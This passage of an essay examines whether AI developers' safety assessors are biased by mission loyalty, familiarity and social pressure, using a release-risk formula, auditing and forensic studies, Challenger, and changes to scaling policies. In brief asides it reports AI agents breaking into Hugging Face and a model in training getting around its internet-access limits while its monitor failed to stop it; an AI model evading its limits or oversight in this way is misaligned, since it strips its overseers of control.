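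Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, thinks the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong comparison. In his view, some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He did not name them, so outsiders can't check the claim against what those companies have done.

The first step is fairly safe as a prediction that someone will eventually build powerful AI. But someone deciding about a release needs to know whether a particular rival will release a comparable model this spring, and the first step is much weaker as a prediction of that.

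### Whether a careful leader lowers the total risk

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives the fullest defence of the second step. He argues that a responsible company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff, customers and good publicity. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed other benefits of its position, including safety methods that other developers now use and its support for California's SB 53.

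The best objection, which appears in the same report, is that a company at the front also speeds up everyone behind it. Rivals can train their own models on its models' answers, work out from its products how it made progress, and raise more money because it has shown that AI pays. Anthropic called these effects a meaningful caveat to its conclusion that the risks were low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's lead is already making OpenAI push harder.

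Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, but he believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. The company also argues that faster progress could reduce some risks, for example by keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's recruiting stories suggest that companies imitate one another, but they don't show how much risk the imitation removes or how much the acceleration adds. It therefore remains unknown whether the strategy raises or lowers risk overall.

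### Whether staying in front requires releases

Revenue from releases pays for the next model. Anthropic adds that it can make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt only by using them in a competitive business. It also says policymakers listen to it partly because so many people use its models.

Anthropic's own conduct is a counterexample, because it had what was probably the best model in the world without selling it. In August 2026 the company disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared more powerful than Mythos, the best model Anthropic offered customers. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, but on a broader index its lead was worth only about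 a month of progress.

A defender can correctly answer that Anthropic could afford to keep Model 2 to itself because it was selling other models, and that a developer releasing nothing would soon run out of money. This is a reason to release some models, but it does little to justify releasing any particular one. Amodei also notes that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. On his account, losing a few months to a rival would weaken Anthropic's influence without ending it.

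### The sum behind a release decision

Accepting the first three steps doesn't establish the fourth, because those steps concern a company's effect over many years, whereas a release decision concerns one model. A hospital can save thousands of lives, but its surgeons still have to ask whether a particular operation is a good idea.

Suppose that releasing a model would add p to the chance of a catastrophe. A rival plans to release its own model, which would add r, and q is the chance that the first release prevents the rival's. The net change in risk is

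p − qr.

If p is 0.5% and r is 1%, the answer depends entirely on q.

| Chance of preventing the rival's release (q) | Risk added (p) | Risk removed (qr) | Net change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5% | 0.3% | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5% | 0.7% | −0.2 |

The release reduces the risk rather than increasing it only when q is above 0.5, or more generally above p/r. If the rival's model is no more dangerous than the developer's own, the release cannot reduce the risk even if prevention is certain.

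Few releases stop a rival outright, but the formula also covers partial effects. If the rival still releases its model but copies a safeguard that makes it 30% less dangerous, the result is the same as q = 0.3. A release can also raise risk by accelerating other companies. If there is a one-in-five chance that it provokes a third company into launching a model that also adds 1%, expected risk rises by another 0.2 percentage points, and q must now exceed 0.7 for the release to do any good.

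Developers also rarely choose between releasing a model now and never releasing it. Suppose q is 0.6 today, so that an immediate release would lower the total risk by 0.1 percentage points. Two more months of testing would cut p from 0.5% to 0.3% but also reduce q to 0.5. Releasing the model after the tests would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points. An assessor could accept every step of "better us than them" and still be right to ask for the two months.

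Safety tests provide evidence about p. Outsiders' tests of the rival's existing models provide some evidence about r, although the rival's next model may be very different. No test measures q, which depends on how executives at another company would react to something that hasn't happened yet. An assessor with great faith in her company's mission may put q at 0.6, while a sceptical colleague puts it at 0.4. With the same p and r, she concludes that the release lowers the risk by 0.1 points, and he concludes that it raises the risk by the same amount. Nobody could show from the test results that either had misread the evidence.

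People who are frightened of AI might seem less vulnerable to this, and many people at Anthropic are frightened. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and said that the people building these systems sincerely believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who had helped review the pilot sabotage report, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Trent regards such warnings as marketing.

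However, greater fear of AI in general does not change the result. If an assessor becomes ten times as worried about every model, p and r both rise tenfold and the threshold stays at q = 0.5. The threshold falls if her worry about rivals' models grows more than her worry about her own company's. With p still at 0.5% and r at 10%, a release that had a 6% chance of stopping the rival would appear to lower the risk. A sincere fear of AI, combined with trust in one's own colleagues, can therefore make releasing a dangerous model feel like a duty.

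### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

An experiment with professional expert witnesses suggests that belonging to a side can easily affect a risk assessment. Daniel Murrie and Marcus Boccaccini, longtime forensic psychology researchers, wondered whether experts could judge a case the same way regardless of who hired them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, they offered 118 experienced psychologists and psychiatrists a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders, and in return the experts agreed to do some paid consulting.

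Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 experts to review offenders' files from the same four real cases. They deceived some experts into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two well-known instruments for estimating how dangerous someone is.

Evaluators who thought the prosecution had hired them rated the same offenders as more dangerous than did evaluators who thought the defence had hired them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* called the effect dramatic and reported that it was much larger on the more subjective instrument.

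This study is closer to the work of safety staff than the motorcycle and company-valuation experiments, because the participants were professionals using standard tools of their own field to estimate a danger to the public. The difference between the two instruments suggests that allegiance can affect a score most when the score depends on the assessor's own judgment. In a release decision, q depends on that judgment more than any test result does. The difference is also a reason to prefer tests with fixed scoring rules when estimating p.

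But the experts had only accepted paid work from what they thought was one side, so the experiment shows the effect of being hired, not of believing in a mission. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* lists possible causes of such an effect, including a feeling of belonging to a team and tunnel vision that draws attention to evidence favouring the client. Either could affect staff at an AI developer, but the experiment doesn't show how strongly.

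Murrie and Boccaccini also chose which side each expert believed they were working for, so the experts' earlier opinions cannot explain the gap between the groups. Outside the laboratory, people choose their own side. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that studies of real cases have found partial experts but cannot explain why they are partial, because some may have leaned towards one side before anyone hired them. The same difficulty arises with safety staff, since Amodei says many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices. An employee who defends the mission may have come to believe in it at work, or may have applied because she already did. In the second case, working for a different developer would not make her neutral.

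### Where the likeness to auditing fails

The advocacy threat is easiest to see when a document about risk also makes a case for the company. Anthropic's February report included a section on the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. The company considered the section of limited importance while the risks were low, but said it might become "more load-bearing" if they rose. The decision to continue would then depend more on Anthropic's opinion of its own good influence. thezvi, commenting on the equivalent section in August, saw some merit in it but wrote that the company obviously could not be objective about the question.

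Amodei has said that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, it would stop. That promise takes effect only when the company's leaders recognise that one of their central beliefs is false, and motivated reasoning makes people slow to recognise this.

The comparison with auditing fails in one important respect. An auditor has no professional reason to take a client's side in a dispute and can correct the problem by refusing, whereas the argument "better us than them" might be true. If q is 0.9 in the example, holding the model back makes a catastrophe more likely, and whoever decides on the release would be wrong to ignore this.

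Auditors do not have to weigh whether a company's products benefit the public or whether a worse competitor would take its customers. If they doubt that the company can survive another year, they have to warn its investors, even though the warning may frighten lenders and help cause the company to fail. The profession can demand strict neutrality from auditors because it does not require them to answer these questions. Somebody at an AI developer has to answer them, so the practical problem is deciding who should do so and at what stage.

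Excluding believers would not solve the problem, because someone who thinks the company should never have existed might set q to zero without examining it, and that is as much a prior commitment as setting it to 0.9. A reasonable and informed third party would want to see the argument for the number, whichever way the assessor leaned.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever its rivals did. If it could not put the necessary protections in place, it was supposed to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. It separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers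 with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy also formally provided for marginal risk analysis, the argument that a developer's own models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose. This overlaps with "better us than them", but it does not require the developer to claim that its release will prevent anything, so it needs no value for q. If a would-be poisoner can already get the same instructions from a competitor's model, then p is close to zero, which researchers can partly check by testing that model.

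One flaw of marginal risk analysis is that it can miss risk that companies create together. Suppose five companies have models that would help a terrorist equally well, and together they raise the chance of an attack by five percentage points. If any one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another, so each company can truthfully report that it adds almost no risk. Together, the five reports would not account for the increase.

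Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that the old rules put pressure on honest assessment. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop development, possibly for years. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its protections were on track. He also doubted that a pause would have persuaded anyone else, since the evidence was too uncertain to show outsiders that the danger was real. Rivals might instead have found it easier to raise money and recruit.

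His account is unusually valuable evidence because people who work on risk assessments seldom publicly describe the pressure on their own judgment. But he was also defending a change he had promoted for about a year. A company can relieve the pressure he described in at least two ways. It can make the consequence of a finding milder, as Anthropic did, or assign the finding to people who do not suffer the consequence.

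Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* is the most balanced outside assessment. They work at GovAI, which researches AI policy, and their first reaction was negative. They thought Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment. They argued that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report admitting an unacceptable risk but justifying the release anyway will not cause the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They wrote that if no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

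They nevertheless came to prefer the new version, because keeping the old commitment and using its escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They judged it better to admit the constraint than to keep a promise the company would not follow in practice. This is a persuasive argument about honesty, but the incentive they describe remains under the new policy, which also allows the company to go ahead by arguing that its models add little risk.

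In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi is more sceptical of flexible rules in general. He wants companies to honour a threshold even if they come to think crossing it is harmless, because people rushing to release a model will rationalise. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax a rule, but would require much stronger reasons when a release is pending.

### When the board and the Trust must approve

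Two conditions bring the special rules into play. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must have concluded that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it must be relying partly on marginal risk analysis to justify going ahead. The Risk Report then has to cover four more subjects:

- how the company's models and protections compare with those of its competitors,
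- how that comparison affected the risk assessment,
- what benefits come from continuing, and
- what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report explicitly.

This is a real safeguard because it gives the argument to people who did not draft it and cannot approve it by default. The Trust's members also have no financial stake in the company, which addresses self-interest but not advocacy. A trustee who accepted the role because she believes in Anthropic's mission might give q the same generous value as the executives do. A trustee or adviser assigned to argue for a low q would help more.

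The company also controls when the rule applies, because its executives decide whether the industry's risk is high and whether a marginal argument played a "major" role. In both February and August, Anthropic rated its main risks as low or very low, so the rule probably did not apply to either report. Karpf and Amodei disagree about whether the risks from other AI systems are unavoidable, but the policy's definition assumes they are by referring to the risks "unavoidably" posed by those systems.

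### What the frameworks say about competitors

Anthropic's policy has always contained some exception for competitors, and the exception has grown. Williams and Freund recount that the first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this when any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said that in that case it would also press the US government to act.

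Before version 3.0, Anthropic began with strict protections and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with a lower level for future models and adds stronger protections if competitors have them or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters a great deal when the assessor is biased, because Anthropic often won't know what its competitors are doing, according to the policy. That uncertainty used to leave the strict protections in place, but now it leaves the company free to proceed.

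Version 3.4 keeps three commitments that depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better protection at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay. Only this third commitment can apply if some competitors are careful and others are not, which is probably the most likely case. The policy then says only that the company would strongly consider a pause.

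OpenAI's April 2025 framework resembles Anthropic's older approach. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders then know when to look more closely. The judgment about overall risk is the weakest, because OpenAI makes it alone and an optimistic estimate would satisfy it.

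Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is looser than OpenAI's. It presents some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little for society if only one company adopts them. Under the framework, the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. The framework has no tests like OpenAI's four conditions, so a Google DeepMind employee who objected to a weakened safeguard would have very little to cite.

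### Amodei's case for slowing down

Seven months after the rewrite, Amodei argued that the industry should improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the same behavior from a more capable group could be catastrophic. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

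Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would admit embedded evaluators from outside organisations, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Democracies would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Training would continue, but companies would take long enough to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. Amodei had seen little use for a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

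If a developer's main rivals have all promised, in an agreement of this kind, to hold back a certain type of model, releasing one prevents nothing. In that case q is close to zero, and the developer has to justify the release on its own safety. The release might also provoke the others to abandon the agreement. Such an agreement would leave believers in the mission and sceptics with much less to disagree about. But an agreement among American companies would not settle q for a developer worried mainly about China.

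Critics of Amodei's proposal for coordinated pacing pointed to Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Trent called "frontier" a word that "functions like a moat", meaning that a slower race would protect the leader. Amodei did present the proposal as having the advantage that developers would not have to give up their commercial position. The proposal may still be right, but his support for it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a loss. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators is stronger evidence, because the company made it without waiting for its competitors.

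### Estimating the risk before deciding whether to accept it

The most promising remedy is to separate two questions that "better us than them" combines. Assessors would first estimate a model's absolute risk, meaning the danger that remains after the company's protections, without lowering the estimate because of what rivals might do. The assessors' views on the mission should not affect this estimate. Other people would then decide whether to go ahead, and would take responsibility for any claim about q. This separation would also reduce the pressure Karnofsky described, because a high estimate would no longer automatically stop development.

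Anthropic has adopted part of this. Its policy requires each Risk Report to analyse the absolute risk from every threat it covers. The company has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. The February report defined absolute risk as the level that would exist if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Under that definition, each of the five companies in the example would have to report the full five points.

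However, the separation applies only to parts of the document. The same internal experts draft the whole report, including the explanation of why the benefits justify the risks, and the same two executives judge the assessment and decide whether to proceed. An assessor who knows she will soon write the case for going ahead may interpret an ambiguous test result more leniently. A stricter separation would require her to sign the estimate of absolute risk before anyone wrote the section on competitors and benefits, and would assign that section to different authors.

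Separation also does not make the first estimate sound. The section of the February report that METR found inadequately supported was about an absolute risk, the risk of models automating research, and its conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Asking people to ignore the mission is of limited use when the evidence is largely their opinions.

Verbal ratings cause another problem. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent security incidents. If "low" can mean anything from 0.1% to 1%, and a rival's model would add 1%, the q needed to justify a release could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1. Almost any opinion about the mission would fit that range. A numerical range with reasons would be less comfortable to publish, but it would show readers how much the decision depended on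 q.

Executives could do the same for q by writing down, before each release, which rival model they expect it to prevent or make safer, and how likely that is. Suppose they estimate a 0.6 chance of prevention for each of ten releases, and the rivals launch on schedule in nine cases. The estimates implied about six preventions and at most one occurred, which is strong evidence that the executives were too optimistic. The record would be less informative if the rivals held back, because nobody could be sure that the releases were the reason.

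## Familiarity, shared culture and social pressure

A company can have one group estimate how dangerous a model is and another decide whether to release it, but members of the two groups may still be friends, believe in the company and attend the same meetings. Accountants would call this a familiarity threat. The term covers at least three influences on judgment: personal ties to the people being assessed, identification with the organisation, and conformity to a group's view.

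### Friends, loyalties and majorities

Suppose an assessor is reviewing safeguards meant to stop a new model from helping hackers. The safeguards failed in 3 of 50 attempts, and the engineer who built them says a fault in the test explains all three failures.

A safety reviewer may take an engineer's word if he is her friend, when she would have asked a stranger for the logs. Because her leniency depends on friendship, she still properly scrutinizes work by people she has never met.

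Identification means that she sees belonging to the company as part of who she is. Its successes feel like her own, and criticism of it feels like an insult. She may never have met the engineer, but she finds it hard to believe that "we" would build careless safeguards.

Conformity works differently, because it can change her answer even when she judges the evidence well. Suppose she thinks the failures are real and the risk is moderate. At the meeting, six colleagues call the risk low before her turn, and she says "low" too. Perhaps she has decided that six able people must know something she doesn't, or she doesn't want to be the one who holds up the launch.

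| Influence | What she would judge too kindly | How a company could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal ties | The work of people she likes | Compare her verdicts on friends' and strangers' work |
| Identification with the company | Anything the company makes | Ask her to assess the company's safeguards and a rival's with the names removed |
| Conformity | Whatever the group has already accepted | Collect ratings in writing before anyone speaks |

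Conformity does most harm where a company relies on having many reviewers. If five people each have an 80% chance of noticing a flaw, and they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. If four of them simply follow the fifth, it is 1 in 5. An outsider would see five names on the report in both cases. The same caution applies to the 200 or more Anthropic employees who receive each full Risk Report.

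### Auditors who identify with a company

Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, surveyed about 250 practising auditors. They measured how strongly each auditor identified with a particular client, using statements like "criticism feels like a personal insult", and asked how likely the auditor was to accept the client's position in a dispute. Auditors who identified more with the client were more likely to accept its position. Experienced auditors and those who identified strongly with their profession were less likely to.

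The survey recorded attitudes and intentions at one moment, so it can't establish which came first. An auditor who gives way to a client for years may grow attached to it as a result. But the finding about the profession matters for safety staff because it suggests that loyalty to one group can offset loyalty to another.

In *The Effects of Employer and Client Identification on Internal and External Auditors' Evaluations of Internal Control Deficiencies*, Stefaniak, Houston and Cornell (2012) gave experienced internal and external auditors a case about weaknesses in a company's financial controls. The internal auditors judged the weaknesses less leniently than the external auditors did and were less inclined to support management's preferred view, even though they identified more strongly with the company. One would expect internal auditors to be more lenient, since they work for the company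 they examine. Stronger identification went with more leniency among external auditors, as Bamber and Iyer would have predicted, but not among internal auditors.

One plausible reason is that an employee who cares about a company wants it to fix its faults, and may not care much whether its managers look good. An external auditor who wants to please a client has to please its managers. But the two groups also differ in training, pay and legal duties, and nobody assigned them to their jobs at random, so identification may not explain the gap between them.

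The result is encouraging for safety staff up to a point. An employee who is proud of her company may be the one most anxious that its model doesn't cause a disaster. However, an internal auditor who reports a weak control usually causes some extra work, whereas an assessor who reports a dangerous model may stop the company's most important launch of the year, so her loyalty also gives her a reason not to report it.

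*An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (King, 2002) responded to the claim by Bazerman and his colleagues that unbiased auditing is psychologically impossible. Participants played managers and auditors for money, and the managers could send friendly assurances that committed them to nothing. Auditors who received these messages tended to trust the managers too much. That bias disappeared when the auditors belonged to a close group whose members felt pressure to follow its norms.

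This was a simple game, and its auditors had formed a group with one another, not with the managers. An AI company's safety staff may instead be closest to the people who build the model, in which case the same social pressure could make them more trusting.

### Normalization of deviance

A group can also change its idea of what counts as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

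The cause was a leak of hot gas through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed each joint, and the designers had not expected the gas to damage them, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, investigated and calculated that the ring could survive much worse damage. Each joint also had a second ring as a backup. The engineers classed the problem as an acceptable risk, and the flights continued.

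After that, the engineers treated some damage as normal. When a later flight came back with more, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted rather than with their original expectation of none. They repeatedly revised their account of what the joint could tolerate, each time with tests and calculations to support it.

The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest at which a shuttle had flown, because cold stiffened the rings. NASA managers challenged the evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle took off at about 36°F (2°C). In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

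Vaughan had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to a schedule. She concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, but that the shared understanding behind the rules had shifted. This is more worrying, because a compliance audit would have found little wrong. But she studied a single disaster, knowing how it ended. Engineers across industries also accept anomalies that turn out to be harmless, and those cases are rarely studied.

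The shuttle's record made the shift easier. Challenger's last flight was the programme's 25th, and all 24 earlier ones had returned safely. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, a run of 24 successes would still have had a probability of

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38.

The shuttle's record was consistent with it being very dangerous. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and management the lower ones.

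AI developers can normalise failure in a similar way. A company finds that a model misbehaves in 1% of tests, releases it, and hears of no serious harm. When the next model misbehaves in 2% of tests, staff may compare it with the released model rather than with the original standard. The best protection is probably to write down beforehand which results would be unacceptable and to keep the original figure in every later report. A company should still be able to relax a standard that was too strict, but readers would see how far it had moved.

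### What the evidence on groupthink supports

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the theory of groupthink in 1972. He thought that close-knit groups under stress, especially those with a forceful leader and little outside contact, start to value agreement over assessing the alternatives realistically. Members keep their doubts to themselves, and each takes the others' silence for consent. His best-known example was the failed American invasion of Cuba in 1961, which President Kennedy's advisers approved even though some had serious misgivings.

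Janis drew on case histories that he had chosen partly because they ended badly. Experiments have supported some parts of his theory much better than others. *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (Flowers, 1977) found that teams considered fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions when their leader pushed his own view, but that how close the members were made no difference. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision Making* (Mullen et al., 1994), which combined the results of a number of such experiments, found that cohesion tended to harm decisions when it came from members liking one another and to improve them when it came from commitment to the task.

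The decision to launch Challenger fits the theory of groupthink poorly, although textbooks often use it as an example. More than 30 people at three sites joined the discussion the night before the launch. Several engineers objected openly, but managers overruled them, which is a problem of authority.

The evidence for simple conformity is stronger. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People almost never got the question wrong alone, but they agreed with the actors about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, they agreed with the others only about one time in twenty. Conformity also fell sharply when people could write their answers privately, so many of them had known the right answer.

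Those results support two easy precautions for a safety team: collecting ratings privately and including at least one colleague who will disagree aloud. Appointing someone to disagree is second best. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that groups produced more and better ideas in response to a sincere dissenter than to someone assigned to disagree.

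### Hiring for mission in a small field

Amodei's account of Anthropic's hiring suggests that AI developers recruit many people who already share their beliefs. The 2024 Interconnects essay *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* describes AI safety at the leading companies as a sincere shared philosophy, centred on the belief that AI differs from every earlier technology. It adds that employees come to mirror their leaders, even if they don't realise it.

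People hired for their belief in a company's mission identify with the company before they start work. They also share blind spots, so the team can catch fewer kinds of mistakes, just as an engineer's test of her own filter misses the problems she overlooked when building it. But a company that ignored applicants' beliefs would hire more safety staff who cared little whether its models were safe.

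The field is also so small that colleagues keep meeting one another in new roles. In 2017 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and disclosed the personal ties involved. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy and shared a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, whom he later married.

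Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, Daniela Amodei is its president, and Karnofsky led the rewrite of its scaling policy. Christiano joined OpenAI's board a few weeks before October 2026, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He also founded the organisation from which METR grew, so these circles include outside evaluators.

Karnofsky's public account of the pressure he felt at Anthropic was more candid than most. But an informed observer would wonder why the company's rule against family ties for outside reviewers does not also cover the employees who write its risk assessments.

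Working in a small professional community may sometimes make people more careful. A researcher who signs a weak report can lose the respect of friends at other companies. But she may also hesitate to criticise someone who could later become her manager.

### The letter of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the weekend, staff began signing a letter demanding that he return and the directors resign. The signatories said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The letter had about 500 names when it became public on Monday, and by that evening more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. Within two days, Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

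Social pressure probably explains some of this unanimity. Once 500 colleagues have signed, a missing name is conspicuous, and anyone who doesn't sign may soon be working for the person they declined to support. Even Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed.

There were other reasons to sign. A planned sale of employees' shares, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, might have collapsed. Many people admired Altman. The directors had explained very little, so even an employee with no personal loyalty to him could reasonably have concluded that they were about to destroy the company for no good reason. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, publicly called on the board to resign. Six months later, he left OpenAI, and *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his criticism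 of the leadership he had helped to save. Evidently, people could support Altman that weekend and still have serious worries about safety.

The signatures are therefore weak evidence about any one person's independence of mind. They are more relevant to the board's authority. Internal auditors rely on a board that can protect them from managers. OpenAI's board had the formal power to remove the most senior manager, but it could not use that power against the combined opposition of the staff. An OpenAI assessor considering whether to take an unwelcome finding to the board would have learned that the board might lose a dispute over it.

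### David Robinson's account

In October 2026 another safety employee, David Robinson, described OpenAI's culture in an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had resigned after three and a half years at the company. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

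Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes Robinson calling his colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". But he said that a company rushing from launch to launch could not take enough care. OpenAI's method, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a system, look for problems and improve the safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable.

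This is close to Vaughan's argument, except that NASA's engineers did not plan to discover the limits of their seals by flying, while at OpenAI, by Robinson's account, learning from failure is the official method. The method has merits, since a developer can't foresee everything that millions of users will try, and airlines became safe partly by studying crashes. It becomes dangerous if staff treat each failure they survive as evidence that they will survive the next. OpenAI strengthened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in, but 凤凰网 recounts a later case in which a model in training got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system alerted employees but did not shut the model down, as it was designed to do.

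Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's account of Robinson's essay, reports that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, or of keeping the financial system stable. He also wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Even without friendship or fear, an assessor who would question an assumption if they had a free week may accept it when the report is due on Friday.

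An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It was also strengthening the security of its test environments, improving live monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. Constantin noted that OpenAI had held back a model that same week, shelving the launch of Astra because it had failed the company's own safety tests.

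That is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI's launches are unstoppable. It only partly answers Robinson, since a company can respect its test results and still give its staff too little time to design good tests. His account carries weight because he worked on 12 launches, but he was one employee, and other teams may have worked at a different pace. Some readers also wanted to know how many shares he had kept or sold.

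Robinson may have absorbed some of the culture he criticised. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the journalist Josh Marshall wrote that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without internalising many of its assumptions. Marshall thought he heard this in how Robinson talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". He says Robinson joined in 2023 doubtful of both the enthusiasts and the people predicting catastrophe, and left unable to rule out that the warnings were right. Robinson's view may have changed because he saw evidence that outsiders lack, or because his colleagues already held that view. If his colleagues influenced him, social influence at an AI company can make people more alarmed as well as more complacent.

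### A shared mission as a professional norm

Defenders of a strong safety culture can cite much of this evidence. Auditors who identified with their profession resisted clients better, King's auditors became less gullible in a close group, and commitment to a task tended to improve a team's decisions. A shared belief that AI is dangerous could work in the same way. A product manager who wanted to skip a test would have to argue with most of the company's staff instead of one worried researcher.

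An Interconnects essay takes roughly this view. It calls a culture of AI safety central to introducing AI well and argues that commercial pressure wears that culture down. Its example is OpenAI, which promised about 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of future AI but could no longer keep the promise as its costs and competition grew. On this view, a developer that hired safety staff for their detachment would lose the people most willing to defend an unpopular test.

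The view has some support from people who left. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew (2026) quotes him as feeling constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He was describing values that his colleagues shared but found difficult to act on, so he had learned from the culture a standard for judging the company, but in his view the culture was not enough to make the company meet it.

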